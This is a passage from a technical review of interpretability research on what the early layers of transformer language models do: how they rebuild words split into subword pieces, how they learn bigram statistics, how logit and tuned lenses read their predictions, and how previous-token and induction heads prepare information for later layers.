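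Three attention heads in layer 1 carry most of the signal. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%, but patching all three at once closes 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. The effect comes from the content the heads copy from the first piece, since exchanging their attention patterns, which determine the positions they copy from, changes almost nothing. The vectors the heads write point slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the width of this model, typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Attention thus contributes only a weak signal for "poor", and how closely that signal aligns with the whole word's embedding predicts moderately well which splits succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52).

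Early attention also moves information between whole words, so these results could reflect something that happens in any text. Busigin and Pinter tested this on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Patching layer 1's attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. This is some of the best evidence for the repair account, because it suggests that layer 1 processes the pieces of a word differently from neighbouring words. A harder test would use neighbouring words that belong together, such as the parts of a name.

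### Words in three or more pieces

Words split into more pieces take a few more layers to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter tested this with words whose splits differ only in the first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which it holds enough information to recover the word. With two pieces, the patch closes 80% of the gap by layer 2. A third piece adds about three layers and each further piece adds less than one, so six-piece words reach the same 80% by layer 6. The distance between the differing piece and the last piece also matters. In three-piece words, layer 3 is enough when only the middle piece differs, compared with layer 5 when the first piece differs.

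The middle pieces help pass information along. "Ic" and "ipa" are the same in both words, so the streams there can differ only in what they have picked up from earlier pieces. When the researchers replaced those streams with the ones from the badly recovered word, recovery at the last piece got worse. Each position matters during a window of two or three layers, and the window shifts by about one layer with each successive position, as it would if information travelled from piece to piece.

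Replacing all the middle positions at once lowers canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. These modest drops suggest that much of the information reaches the last piece directly. In five-piece words, the joint drop is 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position alone, so each middle position can partly make up for the loss of another.

### Why some models need more layers

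Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both stages in all of them. The number of layers varied with how the models represent position. OPT, like GPT-2, adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Llama uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that a head compares by an angle that depends on their position, so the strength of a match depends on how far apart the two tokens are. A third method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the token attending to it.

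According to their summary, the process takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute positions. The table shows the results of patching the whole residual stream at the last piece.

| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed at layer 1, two pieces | Layer that closes 80%, two pieces | Layer that closes 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B; Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B; Llama 2 7B; Gemma 2 2B | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
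| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | OPT 1.3B and 6.7B; GPT-Neo 1.3B; GPT-2 Large and XL | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Their explanation, which they have not tested, is that a head with access to relative position can attend sharply to the previous token and fetch the first piece in one step. With learned absolute positions, the network must first determine that two positions are adjacent, which spreads the process over several layers.

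The comparison is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because position encoding and tokeniser overlap. All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokeniser, but GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. GPT-J reaches the 80% threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which has learned positions but the same tokeniser and training text, reaches it at layer 5. This suggests that position encoding causes the difference rather than the tokeniser, but GPT-J is also more than four times larger. GPT-Neo's percentages are also less certain, because they include pairs that differ in canonicity by as little as 0.05.

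The two groups overlap when depth is measured as a share of the network's layers. GPT-2 XL reaches this point at layer 7 of 48 (about 15%), and Pythia 1B reaches it proportionally later, at layer 3 of 16 (about 19%).

Learned positions don't prevent the first layer from finding nearby tokens, as the "Libertarian" example from the smallest GPT-2 showed. The calculation by Kamoda and colleagues behind that example splits the attention scores into six terms:

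$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

In this formula, $i$ is the current position and $j$ the one it attends to, $e$ and $p$ are the token and position vectors, $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ comes from normalisation. Two terms have no token embeddings in their numerators. For almost all positions, the first, $b\,p_j^\top$, rises steadily towards the current token, and the second, $p_i W p_j^\top$, oscillates but is also high at nearby positions. The resulting preference for nearby tokens is less precise than attention to exactly the previous token, so it is compatible with the explanation for the slower models. The result also shows that a first-layer head can attend to the right piece long before the network has finished recovering the word.

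The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ compares the tokens themselves. For each possible current token, Kamoda and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by this term and scored how well the top of the ranking captured the tokens that most often precede the current one in web text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 had the highest average score, 0.88. When the current token is "iens", the two best matches are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". When it is "Jackson", the best matches are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

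Head 7 therefore finds familiar pairs of tokens whether or not they form a single word, which fits the repair account less well than the "the cat" comparison does. A complete word needs no repair, so something should stop the heads from attending to the previous token when the current one is already a whole word. Kamoda and colleagues leave the question of how GPT-2 does this to future work. GPT-2 may use the space before a word as a cue, since tokenisers like its own usually include that space in the word's first token.

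Models that share the same two stages may still differ in how much of a word's representation is a simple sum of its parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, had models process the two pieces of 3,432 words separately. They then compared the sum of each word's two piece vectors with the vector for the whole word, after finding the rotation that best aligned the two sets. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sum identified the right word well throughout the network. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, the match was good at first but dropped in later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was moderate for the embeddings and almost disappeared afterwards, but it became strong in the middle layers when the models processed both pieces together.

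### Words that the tokeniser really splits

One objection to the canonicity experiments is that they test only words that exist as single tokens. Rare words and names, which do need rebuilding, have no single-token version to compare against. Llama 2's tokeniser always encodes "poor" as one token, so the model presumably never saw it as "po" + "or" in training. The results might therefore show how the model processes unusual input rather than ordinary text. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't answer this objection.

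Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used a method that needs no reference vector. They prompted Llama 2 7B to repeat a word, but in the word's place they inserted the residual stream from the last piece of a naturally split word. If that vector represents the whole word, the model should be able to write out all the pieces. This usually worked with vectors taken after 3 to 5 layers, though some words needed up to 15. Layers 5 to 7 gave the best results, with the model reproducing 64% of the words. For about 23%, no layer worked. The model may have no single representation of those words, or the prompt may fail to extract it.

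The same study also tested whether the model distinguishes words from meaningless sequences. The researchers made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then trained a simple classifier to separate words from nonwords using the model's vector at the last piece. It could hardly do so in the first layers, but at layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the sequence is familiar but the word is incomplete. This suggests that the classifier was not just detecting pieces that often occur together.

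Attention in Llama 2 also depends on whether a word is split. Kaplan and colleagues found that in layers 1 and 2, the second piece of a two-piece word attends more strongly to the first piece than a whole word does to the token before it. In later layers, the second piece attends less strongly than the whole word does. Analysis of GPT-2's weights had not explained this kind of difference.

The researchers also used these vectors to add words that the tokenizer splits to the vocabulary as new tokens, and the results are further evidence that the vectors stand for whole words. They used a linear mapping and a short training run that left the model's existing weights unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model with the new tokens predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% when each new embedding was simply the average of the word's pieces.

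The depth at which a word seems complete depends on the measure. Kaplan and colleagues also split single-token words artificially and checked at each layer whether the residual stream at the last piece was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other. The match became reliable from layer 8 and was best at layer 15, where it held for over 80% of words. Patching suggests that the necessary information is present by layer 2. Both results can be right, because the information may arrive well before it takes a form that resembles an input embedding. The match also held for about 40% of words with a typo, so the process can work even when the pieces vary somewhat.

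The pieces of a split word become harder to find as the word itself becomes easier to read out. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and the ones before it from the residual stream. The probes' accuracy drops sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word, but not at other positions. The same drop occurs at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", which no subword tokeniser would join, but not at their earlier tokens.

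This seems to conflict with the finding that Llama 2 can write out a word's pieces from the vector at the word's last piece. The two results are consistent if the network replaces its record of the separate pieces with a representation of the word, from which later layers can reproduce the spelling. A linear probe would then fail to recover the pieces even though the vector still determines them.

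Feucht and colleagues used the effect to search for the words that a model treats as units. They scored sequences by how much information about their own tokens disappears between layers 1 and 9. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. But the method found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. Others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists", or fragments such as "are brownish". The loss of information is clear on average, but it is a poor way to identify individual words.

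### Whether later layers use the recovered word

Canonicity compares a split word with the model's own vector for the unsplit word, which is not an independent standard of what the word means. As Busigin and Pinter concede, a model could represent a split word differently but equally well, and their measure would count this as a failure. A high score could also be irrelevant to what the model does with the word.

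The canonicity score tracks the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token is the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Patching shows that the link is causal. When the researchers transferred layer 1's attention output from a well-recovered split to a badly recovered one, agreement with the predictions for the well-recovered word rose from 3.5% to 27.6%. Agreement was 60.4% in the well-recovered splits themselves. Transferring a vector from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

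Predicting the next token doesn't always require the meaning of a word, so Kaplan and colleagues also tested factual knowledge. They split the names of countries in two and had Llama 2 name the capitals. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for unsplit names. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which were in about 5% of the layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%, so most of the drop came from losing the recovered name rather than from removing MLP outputs in general.

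Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models a more extreme test, with questions split into single characters. They checked whether each token of the normal text appeared among the five closest matches at any position. They then removed that token's direction from the residual stream at its characters. The models answered far fewer questions correctly when the removal began in the early layers, but starting it later made little difference. When the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer tokens.

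The results differ so much between models that similarity to a word's usual vector can't be the only thing that affects accuracy. Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the tokens and lost 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered slightly more than half, yet lost 2 to 9 points. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56 to 71% and lost more than 30 points. Qwen may represent the words in a form that the measure doesn't detect, a possibility Busigin and Pinter left open for their own measure.

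### Which part of the loss rewards recovery

These tests on finished models don't show which training signal produced the mechanism. After "advanced", the next token might well be "technology", but a model that treats the final "d" as the start of a new word predicts "raft", to make "draft". Recovering the word therefore lowers the loss at the position where the word ends, so the direct training signal would reward it even if no later position used the result. Losses at later positions may also have contributed.

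The artificial splits make it harder to tell what trained the heads to combine tokens. If "poor" never appeared in training as "po" + "or", the model must have learned to combine them from other material. Naturally split words are the obvious candidate, as the repair account would predict. But frequent pairs of whole words could also have trained the heads to combine neighbouring tokens, as the matches for "Jackson" in GPT-2 suggest.

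A defender of the repair account can reply that patching layer 1's attention has about eight times as much effect for split words as for pairs like "the cat" and "a cat", and that attention in Llama 2 treats the second half of a word differently from the start of a new one. Both indicate that the finished mechanism is adapted to split words, but it might still have developed, in a less specialised form, in a model whose tokeniser never split a word.

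## The case that early layers learn the cheapest next-token predictions

GPT-2's tokeniser keeps "San" and "Francisco" whole, so a model that has just processed "San" doesn't need to reassemble a word from pieces. It can still greatly lower its loss by raising the probability of "Francisco". On this account, gradient descent fills the early layers with features that make such predictions because they reduce the loss most for the least computation. Learning these features doesn't require a training signal from later positions, and models can learn even some syntax without one.

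### What the loss rewards when a model sees only the current token

Suppose that a model can use only the current token $a$ to predict the next token $b$. Let $n(a)$ be the number of times $a$ occurs in the training text, $p(b \mid a)$ the fraction of those occurrences that $b$ follows, and $q(b \mid a)$ the probability the model gives to $b$. The total loss is

$$L = -\sum_a n(a) \sum_b p(b \mid a) \log q(b \mid a) = \sum_a n(a)\,\big[H(p_a) + D(p_a \,\|\, q_a)\big]$$

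The entropy $H(p_a)$ depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The divergence $D(p_a \,\|\, q_a)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the bigram distribution, which gives the frequencies of the tokens that follow each token. By the same argument, a model with no context does best by giving each token its overall frequency, the unigram distribution.

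The formula also shows which pairs the model learns fastest. If $s_{ab}$ is the score the model gives to $b$ after $a$, before the final step turns scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ab}} = n(a)\,\big[q(b \mid a) - p(b \mid a)\big]$$

Training adjusts each score more strongly when the first token is more frequent and when the error is larger. A real model's vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so it can't adjust every score separately and only approximates the full table of token pairs.

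A whole transformer sees more than one token, so the same argument applies to longer contexts. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, notes that the more often a context occurs, the closer the loss pulls a model's predictions to the observed frequencies. Most long contexts occur once or never, while short ones recur often.

An invented example shows how much a single pair can be worth. Suppose that "Francisco" makes up 0.001 of all tokens but 0.6 of those that follow "San". In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, a model that knows only overall frequencies has a loss of $-\log_2 0.001 \approx 10$ when "Francisco" appears. A model that knows the pair has a loss of $-\log_2 0.6 \approx 0.7$. Other words also follow "San", and some of them become less probable when "Francisco" gains. Even if those other words occur in the same proportions as in ordinary text,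 the least favourable case, the average saving after "San" is

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.001} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.999} \approx 5.0 \text{ bits}$$

An earlier mention of the Golden Gate Bridge might let the model raise the probability of "Francisco" from 0.6 to 0.95. This would reduce the loss by only another 0.7 bits when "Francisco" appears, and the model would need attention to find the earlier mention.

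The derivation doesn't determine which layer should learn the pair, or whether any layer should. A model with no layers can learn some bigram statistics through its embedding and unembedding. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so without layers it would score "San" after "Francisco" about as highly as "Francisco" after "San". Layers can break this symmetry. The first MLP is a natural place to do so because the current token is still prominent in the residual stream there, but later MLPs could also learn the pair.

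### The order in which models learn n-grams

If gradient descent makes the easiest improvements first, a model's predictions should resemble unigram frequencies early in training, then bigrams, then longer sequences. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), all four models moved towards the unigram distribution before moving away from it, and the effect was particularly strong in the LSTMs, an older recurrent design. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which examined how models learn adjective order, also describes a first phase of rapid unigram and bigram learning that context doesn't yet affect.

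*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) slightly complicates this sequence. The network's similarity to n-gram models peaked early, and after a certain point it resembled the bigram model more than the other n-gram models. But at the very start, it was more like a model that used the preceding words and ignored their order. Learning to use nearby words without their order may therefore be as easy as learning to use only the last word. This would be consistent with the first-layer heads in GPT-2 that spread their attention widely.

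In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with artificial text. They calculated unigram and bigram frequencies in the data used to train Pythia, then generated sequences that followed these frequencies but were otherwise random. A model that relies on bigrams should predict the bigram sequences well, then do worse once it relies on longer patterns, because the sequences contain none.

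Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on unigram and bigram text at many points in training. The loss reached a low between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training, and did so earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000 before falling again. They attribute the later fall to in-context learning, in which the model infers from the beginning of a sequence what kind of text the sequence is. Early in training, the 12B model's loss was the same throughout a sequence, but later it decreased as the sequence went on.

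They also offer a mathematical reason for the order. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the average of these vectors gives the unigram frequencies, and the average products of entries at two neighbouring positions give the bigram frequencies. Averages of this kind are called moments, and longer n-grams correspond to higher ones. Expanding the loss around the average input $\mu$ gives

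$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{1}{k!}\, \nabla^k L(\mu) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\otimes k}\big]$$

The $k$-th term contains the $k$-th moments and the $k$-th derivatives of the loss, and is divided by $k!$. Because $k!$ grows quickly, the terms for long sequences should contribute little at first, so gradient descent should fit the short ones first. Belrose and colleagues proved the correspondence between n-grams and moments, but the argument about learning order is only a motivation, since it assumes that the higher derivatives of an untrained network are well behaved.

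Nguyen studied a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. He compared each of its predictions with a set of rules based on the training text. A rule could keep a token of the context, drop it, or allow any token in its place. During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to the rules that used up to four tokens of context and then away from them, but kept moving closer to rules that used six or seven.

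By the end of training, rules using one token of context matched the model's top prediction only 30% of the time, compared with 78% for rules using up to seven tokens. Even these figures are generous, because Nguyen chose the closest rule for each prediction after seeing it. He therefore says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them. Bigrams matter most early in training, and the finished model's output depends on much more than bigrams.

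The same order appears in networks that aren't transformers. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints from transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. In all three designs, the correlation with n-gram probabilities peaked later for longer n-grams. As the models came to match longer n-grams, they matched shorter ones less well, and this was especially true of large models. The three designs process context differently, so the order must depend mainly on the text and the loss. Michaelov and colleagues tested only words that every model's tokeniser kept whole, so piecing together the word being predicted can't explain the pattern.

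Transformers don't learn every set of n-gram probabilities easily, though. *Can Transformers Learn $n$-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers did worse than simple counting methods when the probabilities were arbitrary. In real text, similar words tend to have similar continuations, which may make its n-gram probabilities easier for a network to learn.

All these studies of real text measure the output of the whole model, so they show when it learns bigrams but not where. A model could learn bigrams first and still store them in its last layer.

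### A small set of weights that predicts bigrams

The search for bigram weights by Chang and Bergen bears on the location. They left the model's weights unchanged but multiplied each one by a number between 0 and 1, and trained only these multipliers. The loss for the search was

$$\text{Loss} = \text{CrossEntropy}(p_{\text{bigram}},\, q_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \cdot \text{average multiplier}$$

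The first term rewards bigram predictions, and the second penalises keeping weights. During the search, the researchers gradually pushed the multipliers towards 0 or 1, so each weight ended up either in or out of the subnetwork. Higher values of $\lambda$ gave smaller subnetworks.

In eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, the best subnetworks' loss on each token had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the loss of a bigram model, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. This would be expected if the subnetworks store bigram statistics, because a larger model has no more token pairs to learn.

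Much smaller subnetworks did almost as well. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, gave a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP held the largest share of the subnetwork at every stage of training. At the end of training, 82% of the subnetwork was in MLPs and 18% in attention blocks. The attention share was mostly in the matrices that determine what a head copies rather than those that determine which tokens it attends to, as expected for a prediction that doesn't depend on earlier tokens.

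The bigram subnetworks' correlation with bigram predictions peaked more than 2,000 steps after the full model's did, so the model apparently kept learning bigrams while its predictions were already moving towards longer patterns.

To find out what the first layer does to the residual stream, Chang and Bergen fitted two linear maps at each layer, one from the stream to the input embeddings and one from the stream to the final activations, just before the unembedding. They calculated the median angle by which each map rotates the stream. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer reduced the angle to the final activations from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees and increased the angle to the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees. The first of the model's 36 layers therefore accounts for about a third of the rotation from the current token's representation to that of the next-token prediction.

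The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this change. In Pythia 160M, the subnetwork's first layer reduced the angle to the final activations from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random sets of weights with the same size and distribution over the network had a far smaller effect. Here the change comes earlier than one might expect from OPT's token detectors, which also promote likely next tokens but occur throughout the network.

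The most direct evidence that bigram prediction takes few weights comes from a second search, in which Chang and Bergen looked for a subnetwork that matched the full model's predictions rather than bigram predictions. When they allowed it only a small number of weights, its predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's. In Pythia 1B, it contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Bigram prediction seems to be the best approximation to the full model that so few weights can provide.

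Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model raised its loss drastically, about as much as removing the subnetwork from the second search. Removing a random set with the same number of weights, distributed the same way across the model, had almost no effect. GPT-2 Large continued the prompt "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks when its bigram subnetwork was removed, but wrote fluently about privacy law when a random set was removed instead. Chang and Bergen don't report matching the magnitude of the weights in the random sets. If the bigram subnetwork contained unusually large weights, this could explain part of the difference.

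The damage is also too great to come only from the loss of bigram statistics. A model that had lost those but could still use its context should produce somewhat worse text, rather than collapse into repeating one token. Chang and Bergen say that removing a circuit should ideally remove only its own contribution to the model's behaviour. The collapse suggests that later layers rely on these weights for something more, perhaps to put the current token into a form they can use. The experiment therefore supports the preparation account as well.

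### The same search in an untrained network

The first MLP also held the largest share of the subnetwork when Chang and Bergen searched Pythia 1B before its first training step. They suggest that this may be inherent in the architecture combined with the next-token loss, possibly because earlier layers receive larger gradients. Since the concentration appears before training, it isn't by itself evidence that training puts bigrams in the first MLP.

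They also tested how much depends on the layers and how much on the embeddings. The table gives the correlation with bigram losses in each case. The GPT-2 column is for a retrained copy of GPT-2 Small.

| What the network contained | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 Small copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
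| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embedding and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embedding and unembedding, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embedding and unembedding, joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

With trained embeddings, random layers produced bigram predictions about as well as trained layers did, so much of the information must be in the embeddings. The layers are still necessary, since the embeddings did poorly without them, but a suitable selection of random weights can evidently replace the trained ones.

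However, these searches had no penalty for keeping weights, and searches without one typically kept about half of them. Such a search is very flexible because it can select from hundreds of millions of random weights. When Chang and Bergen limited the number of weights, correlations were lower in the untrained model than later in training. But the untrained model also had random embeddings, so this doesn't show how much the layers themselves had learned. A better test would combine trained embeddings with random layers and allow only a small number of weights.

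The untrained network also provides some indirect support for the account. The search uses gradient descent to learn next-token predictions through the same architecture, so if it favours the first MLP even among random weights, ordinary training may well favour it too. The first MLP would then be the easiest place to learn bigrams, though the search would be a poor way to show that a particular model had learned them there. Ordinary training also differs from the search because the model is fitted to real text, not to the bigram distribution itself.

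The removal experiment is stronger evidence of training because it tests what the finished model depends on. The overlap with the second search is further evidence, because that search did not target bigrams.

### What the first layers seem to guess

If early layers make predictions that take little computation, those predictions should be readable from the residual stream. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tried this on four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded which next token ranked first at each layer.

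After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia. In the model's final predictions, the figure was about a third. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of the first layer's guesses of these frequent tokens and almost all its guesses of rare tokens. When the final prediction was a word such as "the", it reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a layer with little information about the context does best by guessing frequent tokens, and that later layers refine these guesses.

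The logit lens gave almost the opposite result. When the researchers applied it to the same models, rare tokens dominated the early guesses. To see how two methods can disagree so sharply, let $h$ be the residual stream after some layer, $F$ the sum of everything that later layers add, $N$ the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding. Then

$$\text{final scores} = N(h + F)\,W_U, \qquad \text{logit lens} = N(h)\,W_U$$

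The logit lens assumes that $F$ is zero. If later layers add roughly the same vector to every token, the model can depend on that vector, and the lens will decode the stream incorrectly because it leaves the vector out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as a critical limitation the assumption that an intermediate layer is already in the output's format.

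The lens's errors can be large. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that in GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared in the paper differed by only 0.0068 bits. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the current token, which is rarely a plausible next token. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) points out that a correct answer may be recoverable even from a layer where the lens performs badly.

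Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, which corrects the stream before applying the unembedding:

$$\text{tuned lens} = N(A h + b)\,W_U$$

For each layer, the method trains a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. But if an early layer contains little usable information about the next token, the best the lens can do is give each token its average probability, so its top guess will be a frequent token. The vector $b$ could produce that guess by itself. The frequent guesses would then come from the lens, and would indicate that the early layer contains little such information.

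Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens favours frequent tokens. They found that the average probability it gave these tokens in early layers matched the average in the final layer. This can't settle the question, because a lens that fell back on average probabilities would produce the same match. They also argue that a bias in the lens should appear at every layer, but a fallback would appear mainly in layers with little information.

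Their other check is more convincing. They retrained the lens with "the" weighted 1,000 times less in the training loss. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers, even though predicting it now barely reduced the loss. But they tested only one token, and the lens may have raised the probability of "the" along with that of other frequent words with similar output vectors.

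Even if the guesses come from the model, they don't show whether it has learned unigram or bigram statistics. A perfect bigram model would also guess frequent tokens much of the time, since the most likely word after "in" or "of" is "the". Telling the two apart would require checking whether the guess changes with the current token as bigram statistics predict.

The tuned lens may be too powerful for that test. A fitted linear map can extract bigram predictions directly from the embeddings of Pythia 1B, before any layer has processed them, with a correlation of 0.936 (last row of Chang and Bergen's table). Finding the same predictions after the first layer would therefore not show that the layer made them. Chang and Bergen conclude that the logit lens misses too many intermediate predictions and the tuned lens may find too many. They consider the first-layer rotation compatible with the idea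 that early layers make bigram predictions, but they don't claim that early layers do so.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that removing the directions that most affect the lens also tends to change the model's output a lot. The lens therefore responds to features that the model uses, but the model might use them in later layers without forming a prediction in the first ones.

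A "San" feature in an early layer could lower the loss by raising the probability of "Francisco" directly or by helping a later MLP raise it. In the second case, the feature would also be preparation for a later layer. Early layers therefore don't need to produce a readable prediction to lower the loss.

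## The case that early layers prepare material for later layers

Repeated text provides the clearest example of an early feature that works through a later layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions "The Dursleys" several times. The tokeniser splits the phrase into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". General statistics give little basis for predicting "leys" after "urs", but a model that attends to the name's previous appearance can copy the ending.

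### How a later head continues a repeated sequence

An induction head does this with the help of a head in an earlier layer. When the name first appears, the earlier head at "leys" attends one position back and copies the identity of "urs" into the residual stream. The stream at "leys" now records both the current token and the one before it. When "urs" comes up again, the induction head attends to the first "leys", because the token before it was "urs". It then copies "leys", raising the probability that "leys" comes next.

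Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, worked out weights that would do this in a two-layer model. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ is

$$r_j = e_{t_j} + p_j + M e_{t_{j-1}}$$

Besides the token's embedding and position vector, the stream now contains the previous token, which the matrix $M$ re-codes so that later layers can tell it apart from the current one. The second-layer head at position $i$ then scores each earlier position by

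$$s_{ij} = e_{t_i}^\top A\, r_j, \qquad A = \sum_k e_k (M e_k)^\top$$

where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. If the embeddings have length one and are nearly at right angles to each other, the score is close to 1 when the token before position $j$ matches the current token, and close to 0 otherwise.

One ordinary layer is not enough, because its heads can read only raw embeddings. At the second "urs", a first-layer head could find the first "urs", but that position has no information about "leys", which came later.

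Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a vector, called a key, from each earlier position. They let every head mix each key with the key from the position before:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can search for a position by the token before it, without relying on an earlier layer.

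The researchers measured the effect by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. A model that uses its context well should have a lower loss at the 500th. In ordinary models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models never improved much, but those with mixed keys did, and deeper models with mixed keys improved earlier than ordinary ones.

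In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gain from context. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence, and they noted that these models might have learned several ways of combining layers at the same time. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest model's predictions much worse, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

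Induction doesn't depend on a word being split, as "Dursleys" is. The same heads would continue "The cat sat on the mat" if the sentence appeared twice. The record of the previous token therefore does more than help rejoin split words, and it helps at a later position as well as in a later layer.

### What the model gathers at a name

Factual recall needs much more from earlier layers than induction does, since induction needs only one token's identity. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied factual recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), and included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

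They first prevented the last position from attending to the name in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The model therefore moves important information from the name to the last position fairly late, which leaves many earlier layers to prepare it.

During those layers, the stream at the name's last token accumulates related information. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this stream and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out common words, they calculated what share of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. For the average of the name's token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and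 "Stark".

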